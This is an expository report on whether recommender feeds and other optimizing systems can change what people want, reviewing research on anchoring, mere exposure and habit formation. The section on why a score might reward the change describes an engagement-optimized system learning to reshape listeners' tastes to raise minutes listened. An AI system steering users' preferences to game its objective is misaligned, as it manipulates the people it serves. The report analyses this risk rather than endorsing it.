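# How easily and durably can optimizing systems change what people want?

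## What does it mean to change what someone wants?

A preference is a disposition to rank or choose one option over another, and preference change is a shift in that disposition. Economists, psychologists and philosophers have long argued about how often preferences change and why, often with advertising and addiction in mind. The question now also concerns recommender feeds, chatbots and other optimizing systems, meaning systems that select their outputs to raise a numerical score. The score usually comes from people, and may be based on their ratings or on engagement, which is measured use such as clicks, watch time or messages sent. Such a system can score better by learning what people want or, at least in principle, because what they want has changed.

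### One listener, four possible changes

Suppose a woman listens mostly to pop, through an app that picks the next song. The app keeps playing bossa nova. She skips it at first, then lets it play, and two months later she searches for it herself. Any of four things could have changed.

The app may have changed her beliefs. Perhaps she had never heard of the genre and would have looked for it on the first day if a friend had described it to her. In that case the app informed her, and what she wants from music hasn't changed.

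Only her choices may have changed. Perhaps she has started a job that demands concentration, and quiet music suits it. Choices depend on circumstances and on what else is on offer, so they can change even when the person choosing has not.

Or she may like the music more. Liking is how much a person enjoys something or how favourably she rates it. If she rates the same recording higher in the second month than on first hearing, her liking has risen. Wanting is how strongly she is motivated to seek it out, such as whether she will sit through advertisements, pay or stay up late to hear it. Liking and wanting usually change together, though research on the brain suggests that one can change without the other.

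A preference is different again because it is a comparison. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues report that psychologists use "desire" for an attitude to a single object and "preference" for a ranking of alternatives (*Recognising the importance of preference change*, 2022). The listener may like bossa nova far more than she did and still prefer pop. She may also have come to prefer bossa nova without liking it any more than before, because pop has begun to bore her.

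Even if her preferences really changed, the app may not have caused the change. An induced preference shift is one that would not have happened without the system. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) opens with a weekend of YouTube recommendations turning a casual listener into an obsessed fan, but it also lists other causes of preference change, including age, hunger, scarcity, the approach of a reward, and the act of choosing itself. To attribute the change to the app, one would need to know what happened to similar listeners whose apps did not recommend bossa nova.

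### What choices reveal and what people report

Economists often infer preferences from choices and call them revealed preferences, an idea that goes back to Paul Samuelson in 1938. Recommender systems mostly do the same. According to Franklin and colleagues, companies have largely given up on systems that use people's ratings, because ratings predicted behaviour less well.

Choices are plentiful and often require people to give something up, which makes them good evidence of what people want, but they don't reveal the reasons behind them. Someone who plays bossa nova for forty minutes without interruption may love the music or may have left her phone in the kitchen. More data on behaviour would not be enough to solve this problem. Franklin and colleagues cite a formal result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showing that an observer cannot work out from behaviour alone both what a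 person prefers and how rationally the person pursues it. The observer has to assume something about one to learn the other. Someone who scrolls until two in the morning may prefer scrolling to sleep, or may prefer sleep but fail to act on that preference.

The alternative is to ask people what they want. Their answers, called stated preferences, can capture regret, or a wish to listen less, that clicks do not record. But people do not always answer honestly, and the wording of a question affects their answers. Kanwal and Tran note that people favour a medical treatment more when they read about its survival rate than when they read about its mortality rate, although the probabilities are identical. Stated preferences also vary with whether people are asked to choose between options, rate them or price them.

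So a rise in plays is weak evidence of a changed preference, and so is a changed answer on a survey. The evidence that an app changed someone's preference is stronger when plays and survey answers change together, and stronger still when the change lasts after the app stops promoting the content.

### From urges to values

"What she wants" also covers preferences of very different depths, which Kanwal and Tran sort into four layers. Short-term wants are the urges of the moment, such as hearing that song again now. Instrumental goals are means to an end, such as finding music that helps her work. Identity covers longer commitments about what sort of person to be; she may come to think of herself as someone who knows Brazilian music. Values, such as security, achievement and benevolence, are the most abstract layer and the slowest to change.

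The scheme synthesises earlier research rather than measuring how the mind is organised, and other authors might divide the layers differently. It is useful as a warning about evidence. Kanwal and Tran point out that a method that combines all the layers into one objective will favour whichever signals are easiest to observe. For a feed, those are clicks and plays, which come largely from momentary wants. Evidence that a system can change the top layer is of little help in judging whether it can change the bottom one.

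Franklin and colleagues instead propose a single broad definition: a preference is any mental process, conscious or automatic, that produces a sense of liking or disliking for something. The definition is deliberately broad so that it includes emotions, habits, goals and attitudes, all of which a system might alter. They add two further kinds of preference. Meta-preferences are preferences about one's own preferences, like a smoker's wish not to crave cigarettes. Preference-change preferences are about how one's preferences change. The listener might be glad if a friend won her over to bossa nova, but annoyed to learn that an app had done it without her noticing.

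The two additions help in deciding which changes are acceptable, but the broad definition is less useful for measuring changes. If a habit counts as a preference by definition, nobody can ask whether it reflects what the person prefers, and a definition based on liking cannot describe someone who seeks what she does not enjoy. Researchers can still study both questions if they use the narrower sense of preference, a disposition to rank or choose.

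### Preferences made on the spot

Changing a person's preference assumes that they already had one. According to a large body of decision research, people often have no stored ranking to consult and construct a preference when asked for one. The best-known experiments on this are in *Coherent Arbitrariness* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2003).

In one experiment, 55 business students considered six products, among them wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. Each student wrote down the last two digits of his or her social security number, which served as the anchor, and said whether he or she would buy each product for that many dollars. Each then stated the most he or she would pay. The purchases were real. A random device picked which answer would count, and under the pricing rule students did best by answering truthfully. Students with anchors above the median offered between 57 and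 107 percent more than the rest. Yet their rankings were sensible, with more than 95 percent valuing the keyboard above a computer trackball and the better wine above the ordinary one.

Five further experiments, built around unpleasant experiences, produced the same pattern.

| What people valued | People | Anchor | Low-anchor result | High-anchor result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cordless keyboard | 55 | Two digits of social security number | $16 (lowest fifth) | $56 (highest fifth) |
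| Noise, 10 to 60 seconds | 132 | 10¢ or 50¢ | 40¢ | 60¢ |
| Noise, 100 to 600 seconds | 90 | Three digits of social security number | $3.55 | $5.76 |
| 60 seconds of noise, by auction | 53 | 10¢ or $1 | 67¢ | $2.11 |
| Third of three different noises | 44 | 10¢, 50¢, 90¢, rising or falling | 45¢ (10¢ first) | 63¢ (90¢ first) |
| Noise endured to avoid a vinegar drink | 59 | One or three minutes | 82 seconds | 162 seconds |

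The noise was a good choice because everyone heard it before naming a price, so they knew what they were pricing. People sensibly asked for more money to hear longer noises, but the anchor set the base level. In the second experiment, the high and low groups showed no sign of converging over nine rounds. In the auction, bids within each group converged on that group's own arbitrary level. When people saw three anchors in a row, the first influenced their prices more than the latest.

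Ariely and colleagues call this pattern "coherent arbitrariness". Their explanation is roughly that a person starts with a range of acceptable prices, say $5 to $30 for an ordinary bottle of wine. When asked whether they would pay $25, they have to decide, and the range doesn't determine the answer. They then treat that decision as a precedent, so if they decided the ordinary bottle is worth $25, they conclude that the rare one must be worth more. Because their later choices are consistent with the first, all of them seem to come from a stable preference.

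The anchor seems to have changed the price people put on the noise, but not how much they disliked it. At the end of the third experiment, the students ranked the noise against ten other nuisances, such as missing a bus or buying spoiled milk, and the anchor had no detectable effect on the ranking. In the fifth, people chose between the noise and having a finger squeezed in a vise, and again the groups did not differ reliably. Both tests were small and could have missed a modest effect. The effect on prices does not depend on money itself, since in the vinegar experiment the anchor shifted a trade between two experiences, though it was the same trade the anchoring question had asked about.

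The original effects have not replicated well. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012), in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, repeated the product experiment in a laboratory at UCLA, using computer-generated random numbers instead of social security digits. Among 79 students who set selling prices, the correlation between anchor and price ran from −0.11 to 0.21, compared with 0.32 to 0.52 in the original. For five of the six goods, students in the top fifth of anchors asked 1.1 to 1.4 times as much as those in the bottom fifth; the original ratios were all above two. A version with buying prices showed no reliable effect, and one with lotteries showed none. Fudenberg and colleagues allow that weak anchoring may remain, since all six ratios in their first experiment were above one. They had also changed some of the goods and moved from a classroom to a laboratory,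 which might explain part of the difference in results.

The wider literature helps explain the conflict. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* (Schley and Weingarten) pooled 2,601 results on anchoring in judgments of all kinds and found a large average effect, about 0.8 standard deviations. (Standard deviations here express the size of a shift relative to how much people differ from one another on the same measure.) The effect was smaller or absent when the anchor was a random number or when people had money at stake. The social security experiment had both a random anchor and money at stake. The evidence on money is mixed, because a preregistered study of 1,968 people in the preprint version, *50 Years of Anchoring*, did not find that incentives made a difference. *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments* (Yoon, Fong and Dimoka, 2019) reports that anchoring replicates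 strongly for factual questions but inconsistently for the value of products.

Anchors seem to work best when they look informative, so we shouldn't conclude that any arbitrary number can triple what people will pay for a keyboard. Feeds may still influence people this way, because recommendations do look informative. Listeners may take a song's top slot as a sign that it is good or that it suits them. But an influence that works by seeming informative at least partly changes what people believe, and some economists would say that most apparent changes in taste are also partly changes in belief.

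### The case for stable tastes

The classic statement of that view is *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977), by the economists George Stigler and Gary Becker, who held that tastes "neither change capriciously nor differ importantly between people". They took up the cases that look worst for the claim (addiction, habit, advertising and fashion) and offered explanations that kept tastes fixed. They attributed changes in behaviour to changes in prices, in information or in what the person has accumulated through experience.

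Music was one of their examples, and it fits the listener. On their account, she has always wanted the same thing, to enjoy music, and hours of listening to bossa nova have made her better at enjoying it. She now picks it more often because she enjoys each hour of it more than she used to. Becker (1996), in *Accounting for Tastes*, later generalized the idea, treating past experience as a stock of "personal capital" and the influence of other people as "social capital". He and the economist Kevin Murphy also analysed advertisements as complements to the goods they advertise, as Chicago Booth's *Accounting for Tastes* describes. A complement makes another good more worth having, so an advertisement can raise demand without altering anyone's tastes.

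An essay in Mises Daily, also titled *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, objects that if someone liked chocolate ice cream last year and likes vanilla this year, we would ordinarily say that her tastes had changed. This disagreement is partly about words. Stigler and Becker use "tastes" to mean something deeper than a ranking of flavours, and those deeper tastes can stay the same while a disposition to choose vanilla changes. A more serious worry is that the theory is hard to refute. If nobody measures the accumulated stock of experience, a theorist can always suppose that it changed by enough to explain the new choice.

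The anchoring experiments directly challenged the idea that tastes are stable, because they moved valuations while trying to hold experience and information constant. Given the replications, that challenge is weaker than it looked in 2003. But Ariely and colleagues' logical point still holds. People who merely remember their past choices and stay consistent with them will respond to prices in an orderly way, just as people with fixed preferences would, so orderly demand doesn't prove that tastes are stable. In *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value*, the same three economists also question whether people reliably know if even a familiar experience is pleasant.

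For optimizing systems, the stable-tastes view is most useful as a check on claims that a feed has changed a preference. The feed may only have changed what the person knew or how much effort each option took. But even if tastes are stable, a feed can still be responsible for changing what someone chooses. If the app played the listener a lot of bossa nova, it supplied the experience, and she would now choose differently from how she would have chosen without it. That is an induced preference shift, whether we call it a change in taste or in capital.

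### Why a score might reward the change

Suppose the app's score is minutes listened. It can raise the score by finding songs that suit the listener as she is. But a listener with a settled taste for a genre the app has plenty of will be easier to predict and will stay longer than one with fickle, eclectic tastes. If some sequence of songs tends to turn the second kind of listener into the first, it will lead to more listening later, and a training process that favours whatever increased listening may come to favour that sequence. This can happen without anyone intending it and without the software having a concept of a preference. The underlying difficulty, according to Kanwal and Tran, is that the system helps produce the signals it is built to optimize. Whether changing the listener scores best depends on how the designers set the score and how far ahead the system plans.

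The importance of a change in what someone wants depends on how large it is, how much effort it takes to produce, and how long it lasts once the influence stops. The anchoring experiments show why all three matter. A single question produced a large shift in prices, at least in the original studies. In the second experiment, the gap between the high and low groups persisted through all nine rounds, even as prices overall drifted down. But that experiment lasted only about 25 minutes, and nobody knows whether the gap would have lasted a week.

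## Does repeated exposure make people like things more?

The anchoring experiments had to ask people a question to shift the prices they named. Repeated exposure may change preferences without even a question. Psychologists use the term "mere exposure effect" for people coming to like something more simply because they have met it before, without any reward, argument or new information. Every feed shows some things more often than others, so if the effect is large and lasting, a recommender system could change what people like as a by-product of ranking, and cases like the bossa nova listener's would be ordinary.

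### Words, characters and faces

Modern research on the effect begins with the psychologist Robert Zajonc's *Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure* (1968), which starts with correlations. Students picked the more favourable word in each of 154 pairs of opposites, such as "able" and "unable", and in 126 pairs their choice was also the more common word in print. They also liked common flowers better than rare ones. But the causation could run either way. People may like roses because they see them often, or gardeners may grow many roses because people like them. Play counts from a music app have the same ambiguity.

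Zajonc therefore ran an experiment in which 72 people practised pronouncing nonsense words that they believed were Turkish. Each person saw two of the words 25 times, two 10 times, and so on down to two they never saw. How often a given word appeared varied from person to person, so the result could not come from some words sounding nicer than others. Afterwards people guessed, on a seven-point scale, whether each word meant something good or something bad. For all 12 words, people who had seen the word often guessed a more positive meaning. A second experiment used invented Chinese-like characters, which people only looked at for two seconds at a time, and found the same effect for 11 of 12. A third showed people yearbook photographs of men and asked how much they might like each one. Nine of the 12 men got higher ratings from people who had seen their photographs often.

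Only the ratings of photographs measured liking directly, and they gave the least consistent result. For the words and characters, ratings rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of exposures, so going from one exposure to two raised them about as much as going from five to ten. Zajonc used this to explain why another team had found no effect with ordinary English words. When someone has already seen a word a thousand times, ten more exposures add almost nothing.

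### From a rising line to a curve

*Exposure and Affect* (Bornstein, 1989) pooled a little over 200 experiments from the first two decades of this research. The average correlation between exposure and liking was about 0.26, a respectable effect for psychology, equivalent to a difference of roughly half a standard deviation between two groups of equal size. According to Simply Psychology's *Mere Exposure Effect*, effects were larger for complex things than for simple ones and larger when each exposure was brief, but the published experiments may overstate the average because experiments that find no effect are less likely to be published.

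An average effect says little about what happens on the fiftieth showing. In 2017 the psychologist Matthew Montoya and colleagues took up that problem with 268 curves from 81 articles, each tracing how people's evaluations changed with the number of exposures. In simplified form, they fitted

liking = a + b·n − c·n²

where *n* is the number of exposures, *b* measures the initial rise and *c* measures how strongly the curve bends back down. Liking peaks at n = b/2c. The pooled data supported both the rise and the bend, so the best description was an inverted U in which people warm to something and then cool.

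Montoya and colleagues found the inverted U for every kind of visual material but not for sounds. It appeared when each exposure lasted less than ten seconds or more than a minute, but not in between. It also appeared whether people saw one item repeatedly or many items mixed together, and when they rated the items after the whole series. In *Headlines win elections*, Pfister, Schwarz and colleagues (2023) conclude from this literature that about ten presentations tend to produce a reliable gain, that 30 or more can reverse it for some materials, and that the gain is smallest at around 40.

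Repeated exposure almost certainly has diminishing returns, but whether further repetition makes people dislike something depends on the material and how they encounter it. A negative squared term in the fitted curve doesn't show that liking falls, because liking that only levels off also produces one. The formula then puts a peak somewhere, even if no experiment tested that many exposures.

### Three explanations, and what each implies for a feed

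Zajonc thought that people are wary of anything new, and that if they meet it repeatedly and nothing bad happens, the wariness fades and their attitude improves. In support, he showed people nonsense words and measured their skin response, a sign of arousal. The response to a word shrank with repetition and levelled off after seven or eight showings. A word that first appeared late in the series still set off a strong response, so people weren't just getting used to the experiment. But a weaker response might mean less interest rather than less fear. If wariness is the explanation, a feed will increase liking most for content that is unfamiliar to the person, and the gains will stop once it becomes familiar. Later theorists added boredom to the account, as *The Influence of Art Expertise and Training on Emotion and Preference Ratings* describes. They held that boredom sets in sooner for simple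 things because there is less in them to learn.

Other psychologists attribute the effect to fluency, the ease with which the mind processes something. A song is easier to follow on the fifth hearing than on the first. Some think people like the ease itself. Others think people notice the ease, don't know where it came from, and conclude that they must like the song. If the second explanation is right, the effect should shrink when people know they have heard the song before, for example from a label reading "you played this last week", because they then have a better explanation for the ease.

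The evidence on whether the effect depends on awareness has become more mixed over time. In 1980 William Kunst-Wilson and Zajonc flashed irregular shapes at people for about a thousandth of a second each. People could not later tell the old shapes from new ones, yet they preferred the old ones in about 60 percent of pairs, as Simply Psychology recounts. *Stimulus Recognition and the Mere Exposure Effect* (Bornstein and D'Agostino, 1992) cites pooled evidence that effects are larger when people are unaware of what they have seen. But Fox and Burns, in *The mere exposure effect for stimuli presented below recognition threshold*, found no effect for unrecognised material in three experiments, and *Mere Exposure Effects on Implicit Stimulus Evaluation* reports more robust effects among people who accurately remembered how often they had seen each item. Repetition in a feed can therefore probably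 work even when people notice it.

*Salience Theory of Mere Exposure* (Mrkva and Van Boven, 2020), the newest of the three accounts, argues that people come to like frequent items more because those items stand out from the others around them and win the competition for attention. Suppose one app plays a bossa nova track nine times and every other track once, while another app plays every track nine times. The fading wariness and fluency accounts both predict that liking for the bossa nova track will rise equally in the two apps, while the salience account predicts a rise mainly in the first.

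Mrkva and Van Boven ran a version of this test, separately varying how often an item and the other items appeared. When an item appeared nine times, people liked it more if the others appeared less often than that, and the absolute number of showings had no significant effect. A comparison across older experiments with Chinese characters fits this result, but it is only suggestive because those experiments differed in other ways. On a scale from −3 to 3, characters shown nine times averaged 0.77 when others in the series appeared three times, 0.20 when others appeared 81 times, and −0.02 when others appeared 243 times.

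If repeated exposure increases liking mainly by making an item more salient, the effect in a feed depends on each item's share of the showings, so promoting all items equally would not increase liking for any of them. Salience also makes opinions more extreme. An item that a person already dislikes would therefore gain little from promotion, because the stronger dislike would offset the added liking.

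### Boredom, attention and first impressions

Whether people tire of music they hear repeatedly depends on how they listen. Madison and Schiölde (2017), in *Repeated Listening Increases the Liking for Music Regardless of Its Complexity*, gave 15 adults 40 unfamiliar instrumental excerpts, each about a minute long, to hear roughly once a day for four weeks. Most people played them while cooking, cleaning or driving. Average liking rose over the 28 hearings for both simple and complex pieces, with no sign of a downturn. Szpunar and colleagues (2004), in *Liking and memory for musical stimuli as a function of exposure*, compared background listening with close listening. People who heard music in the background liked it more with more plays, up to 32. People who listened closely to realistic music came to like it more and then less. Simply Psychology describes an older experiment in which 30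 plays of a song in a row turned more people against it than towards it.

Streaming apps can come close to the conditions in which listeners did not get bored, because an app can space out its repeats and people often play it while doing something else. But Madison and Schiölde had few listeners, all of whom had agreed to 40 minutes of music a day. The experiment also had no excerpts that people heard only at the start and the end, so ratings may have drifted upwards for some reason other than repetition. The best predictor of liking was whether the person already listened to similar music.

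The same experiment fits poorly with a strong version of the salience account. All 40 excerpts played equally often, so none stood out from the rest by repetition, yet people still came to like them more. I would guess that several mechanisms operate and laboratory slideshows happen to favour salience, though the excerpts could instead have stood out from all the other music in the listeners' lives.

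Repeated exposure does not always increase liking, and the first few repetitions can reduce it. In *The uncanny valley of familiarly unfamiliar voices*, university students liked voices less after two or five hearings than voices they had never heard, and liked them more only after eight. In a 2022 doctoral thesis, *The cognitive-affective mechanisms of the mere exposure effect*, Pestonji found no effect in the first three of seven experiments, then turned to designs that had produced strong effects for other researchers.

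A person's starting attitude also limits the effect. In *The mere exposure effect depends on an odor's initial pleasantness*, Delplanque, Coppin and colleagues (2015) had 40 people sniff seven felt-tip pens, six scented and one unscented, in each of six sessions at least a day apart. Pleasantness ratings rose for the unscented pen and for two mildly pleasant smells, lilac and shampoo, and perhaps for leather. They did not improve for the cheese and faecal smells, or for strawberry, which people had liked best from the start. Delplanque and colleagues argue that strawberry's ratings still had room to rise, by an average of 95 points on a 600-point scale, but with so little room many people must already have been near the top.

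### What one more exposure is worth

The scentless pen's rating rose by 111.1 points out of 600 between the first and sixth sessions. Dividing that by the five repeat exposures gives a simple estimate of about 22 points per exposure, or nearly 4 percent of the scale.

The music experiment had 28 hearings. If pleasantness ratings rose 22 points with each repeat over that many sessions, they would rise about 600 points in total, the full length of the scale. People who began near neutral would give an odorless pen the highest possible rating about halfway through.

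It is a mistake to assume that every repeat adds the same amount of liking. If the gain follows Zajonc's logarithm, the same 111.1 points imply about 43 points for the first repeat and under 10 for the sixth, with a total of about 207 by session 28. An inverted U would give an even smaller total. A straight line, a logarithm and an inverted U can all pass through the same two measurements, so we cannot use those measurements to choose between them. The pen was also the most responsive of the seven items, and people rated its smell as stronger by the end, which suggests that they were partly imagining it. A model of a feed that adds a fixed amount of liking per showing would also wrongly treat every repeat as equal.

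### Outside the laboratory

Some field results resemble the laboratory ones. Simply Psychology describes an experiment in which four women of similar appearance attended a university course 0, 5, 10 or 15 times without speaking to anyone. At the end of term, students rated the women who had attended more often as more attractive. In another study, students were more likely to vote for a fictitious candidate for a student editorship after seeing campaign posters. But one early study of radio found that sales of songs eventually fell as stations played them more, although many fans may already have owned the record by then.

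In a much larger test, Bradley Shapiro, Günter Hitsch and Anna Tuchman (2021) estimated the effect of television advertising on sales for 288 consumer brands and found it to be much smaller than earlier research had reported. For a typical brand, doubling the advertising would raise sales by only about 1 percent, and for more than 80 percent of brands the last dollar spent on advertising lost money. Sales don't directly measure liking, and advertisements do more than repeat a name, but the result fits the logarithmic curve. Most shoppers have already seen an established brand many times, so another month of advertisements adds little. Repetition may have more effect for a new artist on a music app, whom most listeners haven't heard before.

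How much repeated exposure helps a politician depends on what else people know about them. Pfister and colleagues had people browse 40 pages of an invented newspaper while tracking share prices for a small bonus. Nearly all the headlines mentioned one politician, called Smith for some readers and Jones for others. In a mock election afterwards, 82 percent voted for the frequently mentioned politician when the news was neutral or mildly positive, and 63 percent did when good and bad news balanced out. When the news was clearly negative, 42 percent did, which was not reliably different from an even split.

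These voters had only a name to judge by. Pfister and colleagues also describe a field experiment on Twitter, in which people followed a real politician's posts for a month. They felt warmer towards the politician than a comparison group did, but their votes did not detectably change. In this report's terms, their liking rose, but their preference between candidates did not visibly change.

### When the repeated thing is an argument

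Feeds also repeat claims, and repetition makes claims seem truer, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. Fluency may explain this too, if people take the ease of reading a familiar claim as a sign that it is correct. This effect changes belief, though, rather than liking.

In *The "multiple exposure effect" (MEE)*, Epstein, Newland and Tang (2025) tested how repeated exposure to biased content affected 1,488 undecided American voters, using imitations of Google, Twitter and Amazon's Alexa. They measured the percentage increase in the number of people inclined to vote for the favoured candidate. If 50 people in a group leaned that way beforehand and 60 did afterwards, the increase is 20 percent.

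| Simulated platform | After one exposure | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google search | 14.3% | 20.2% | 22.6% |
| Twitter | 49.7% | 61.8% | 69.1% |
| Alexa | 72.1% | 91.2% | 98.6% |

The effects accumulate, as Epstein and colleagues had speculated, but on every platform the first exposure produces most of the change and each later one adds less. People's reported liking and trust generally moved too. These changes can't all be attributed to repetition, because two-thirds of the results in the second round of the search experiment were new. People were reading more material on the same side, and someone who reads more reasons to support a candidate may sensibly become more supportive. The experiments were not preregistered, and people answered the same questions again right after each round, which may have encouraged them to give the answers they thought were expected after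 reading the material.

Longer exposure to real articles gives a more mixed result. Secară and Opre (2026), in *Impact of Repeated Exposure to Polarized Health-Related News*, sent people in Romania an article a day for two weeks. Some read only favourable articles about dietary supplements, some only unfavourable ones, some a mixture, and a control group read about space. Among the 228 people who finished, attitudes improved by 0.30 standard deviations in the favourable group and fell by about 1.02 in the unfavourable group. If mere exposure to the subject had mattered much, that fall should have been smaller. The mixed group's attitudes also fell, by 0.50, but because of a technical error these readers always got an unfavourable article just before each assessment.

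The drop of a full standard deviation probably overstates the effect, since the unfavourable group ended only 0.32 below the control group. The questions also measured mostly beliefs: whether supplements work, whether they do harm, and whether the person would recommend them. A reaction-time test of automatic associations, which comes closer to measuring gut feelings about supplements, showed no significant change.

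### After the repetition stops

Most of these experiments measured liking within minutes of the last exposure. The few with a delay suggest that the effect can last for days. In a 1937 experiment that Zajonc reviews, Abraham Maslow showed students 15 paintings on four consecutive days. Six days later they still liked those paintings more than unfamiliar ones by the same artists. Seamon, Brody and Kauff, in *Affective discrimination of stimuli that are not recognized*, found that people's preference for briefly flashed shapes did not weaken after a delay. The gains in the odour study lasted at least from one session to the next, typically three days.

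There is much less evidence about effects over months. One study randomly assigned students to seats on the first day of a course and found that sitting near each other predicted friendship a year later, but those students had a year to talk to each other, so exposure alone may not explain the friendships. Neither Epstein and colleagues nor Secară and Opre tested people again after a period without the material. Madison and Schiölde came closest to how people use a music app, by having participants listen daily for four weeks, but they took their last ratings when the listening ended.

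## When does repetition become a habit, and is a habit a preference?

Daily listening may create a habit as well as change how much someone likes the music. If the bossa nova listener opens her app every morning as she sits down on the bus, she may eventually open it without deciding to. Psychologists call a response a habit when a familiar context triggers it, largely regardless of how much the person currently values the outcome. When a feed's score depends on engagement, opening the app automatically counts as much as opening it deliberately.

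### From a decision to a trigger

On the first few mornings, the listener opens the app because she expects to enjoy the music. The bus seat is the context, opening the app is the response, and the music is the reward. Each time the reward follows, the link between the seat and the response grows stronger. After enough mornings, sitting down prompts her to open the app before she thinks about music. The reward helped build the link but isn't part of it, so she can keep opening the app even after she stops enjoying the music.

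Wood and Neal (2007), in *A new look at habits and the interface between habits and goals*, place these links in procedural memory, which stores how to do things rather than facts about them. People can form them without meaning to, as long as the action and the context keep occurring together. Someone who opens the app just as often, but at different times and in different places, has less of a pattern to learn. (Some rewards, such as a funny video, also arrive unpredictably, which may have effects of its own.)

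### Does the reward still matter?

The standard test for a habit is to make the reward less valuable and see whether the behaviour continues. Counting repetitions isn't enough, because someone who opens an app forty times a day may want to open it each time.

Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson developed this outcome-devaluation test with rats in the early 1980s. Hungry rats learn to press a lever for food pellets. The researchers then let them eat pellets until they are full, or make the pellets nauseating, before returning the rats to the lever. No pellets arrive during the test, so the rats cannot learn anything new from pressing. After moderate training, these rats press less than rats that still want the food, but after extensive training they keep pressing.

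The same change has been much harder to show in people. In a 2009 experiment by Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues, people pressed keys to earn two snacks, then ate one of them until they no longer wanted it. Those with three days of training kept pressing for the unwanted snack more than those with one day. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) then reported five attempts to produce habits through longer training, with about 300 people in all. In two of them, people pressed pedals to avoid electric shocks or loud noises, until the researchers visibly disconnected the electrode on one wrist or removed one earpiece. A third used coins worth points, and the last two repeated the snack experiment.

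None of the five experiments showed that longer training made people less sensitive to the reward's value. In the two snack experiments, the three-day groups averaged about 8,600 and 11,400 key presses, against roughly 2,000 in the one-day groups, yet both groups pressed less for a snack they had just filled up on. In the second snack experiment, de Wit and colleagues added a speeded test, because time pressure should favour habit. Out of 27 chances, people pressed about 22 times for the snack they still wanted and fewer than three times for the other.

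Three days may be too short to form a habit. The tasks also switched between two keys, whereas the rats had one lever. Tricomi's participants lay in a noisy brain scanner, which may have made it harder to think about what they were doing. Or people may have formed habits but overridden them. The test cannot distinguish a strong habit from weak deliberate control, because either one would keep a person pressing.

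Later experiments have not settled the matter. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* produced habits through longer training on a phone app, but the most engaged participants, who trained more and earned more rewards, were more likely to stay sensitive to the reward's value. *Experimental habit formation using smartphone applications*, a preprint, found no robust effect of extended training. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, tried the main alternative test, in which responding now prevents the reward, and it did not detect habits either. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, argue that positive results can also mislead, because researchers who fail to devalue a reward properly mistake deliberate actions for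 habits.

The more persuasive evidence comes from habits that people already had. De Wit and colleagues describe a field experiment in which researchers gave people stale popcorn. People with a strong popcorn habit ate more of it in a cinema, but the strength of their habit made no difference in a meeting room. This is roughly what the theory predicts, though the researchers had not randomly assigned the habits.

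Habits probably guide some everyday behaviour, but thousands of repetitions over a few days do not reliably make people indifferent to what they get. Heavy use of an app is therefore weak evidence of a habit in the strict sense.

### How long a habit takes to form

The popular figure of 21 days comes from a self-help book, *Psycho-Cybernetics*. A better-founded estimate comes from Lally, van Jaarsveld and colleagues (2010), in *How are habits formed*. They asked 96 volunteers, mostly postgraduate students, to pick a healthy behaviour and do it once a day after the same cue for 84 days, for example eating fruit with lunch. The volunteers regularly rated how automatic it felt, on a scale from 0 to 42. Lally and colleagues then fitted a curve to each person's ratings:

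automaticity = *a* − *b*·e^(−*ct*)

Here *t* is the day, *a* is the plateau, *b* is the total rise and *c* is how fast the rise happens. Early repetitions add more than later ones, as they do for liking. The median time to reach 95 percent of the plateau was 66 days. The middle half of people took between 39 and 102 days, and the full range was 18 to 254 days.

The 66 days often quoted as the time a behaviour takes to become a habit is closer to the time at which the habit stops growing. With the study's median values (*a* = 35, *b* = 30, *c* = 0.042), half of the rise happens in the first 17 days. Missing a single day lowered the next rating by only about 0.3 points.

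The estimate is also less precise than it sounds. Of the 82 people who supplied enough data, it uses only the 39 whose ratings fitted the curve well, and the longest times are extrapolated far beyond the study's 84 days. In *The Shape of Habits*, a plan to repeat the work with 800 people, de Wit, Bieleke and colleagues calculate that if those 39 people are ranked by how quickly they formed the habit, the confidence interval for the median runs from the 13th person's time to the 27th's.

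*Time to Form a Habit* (Singh, Murphy and colleagues, 2024), the most recent meta-analysis, covers 20 studies and 2,601 people. Habit scores rose by about 0.69 standard deviations on average during the interventions. But only four of the studies, including the one by Lally and colleagues, measured how long habits took to form, and most of the 20 had a high risk of bias. In the study of healthy eating, where the median time to form a habit was 59 days, only 23 percent of participants reached the threshold for a habit.

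Researchers can also study habits by watching what people do instead of asking them how it feels. *What can machine learning teach us about habit formation* (2023), by Anastasia Buyalskaya and colleagues, used over 12 million observations of gym attendance and over 40 million of hospital handwashing. For each person, an algorithm learned which features of the context, such as the day of the week or the time since the last visit, best predicted the behaviour. The researchers treated a habit as formed once the person's behaviour had become about as predictable as it would get. Caltech's *No magic number for time it takes to form habits* reports that this took an average of about six months for the gym and a few weeks for handwashing.

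| Behaviour | Time to form |
|---|---|
| Eating, drinking or exercise of the person's choice | Median 66 days (range 18 to 254) |
| Healthy eating | Median 59 days (range 4 to 335) |
| Healthy eating and self-weighing, from memory | Mean 91 days (standard deviation 55) |
| Stretching in the morning | Mean 106 days |
| Stretching in the evening | Mean 154 days |
| Going to the gym | Mean about six months |
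| Handwashing in hospital | Mean of a few weeks |

These times are not strictly comparable, because the studies define a habit differently. Predictable behaviour isn't necessarily automatic, since someone may go to the gym every Monday after careful thought. Buyalskaya and colleagues found that more predictable gymgoers responded less to a programme meant to increase attendance, which fits the idea that habits weaken the effect of rewards. But the supplement, *Context-sensitivity of behavior in field data* (Buyalskaya, Ho and colleagues, 2023), reports no evidence of insensitivity to changes in reward within individuals.

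None of these behaviours is much like checking a phone. Singh and colleagues excluded studies of stopping unwanted behaviour, including cutting down on social media, and in most of the studies people were trying to form the habit. Opening an app is easier than going to the gym and can happen dozens of times a day, so I expect the habit to form nearer the handwashing end of the range. None of these studies tested that.

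### Habit as a stock of past use

Economists use "habit" differently. In the model that Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy published in 1988, using something today raises the value of using it tomorrow, so past use is one form of Becker's personal capital. People in the model know that using more now will make them want more later, and they take that into account.

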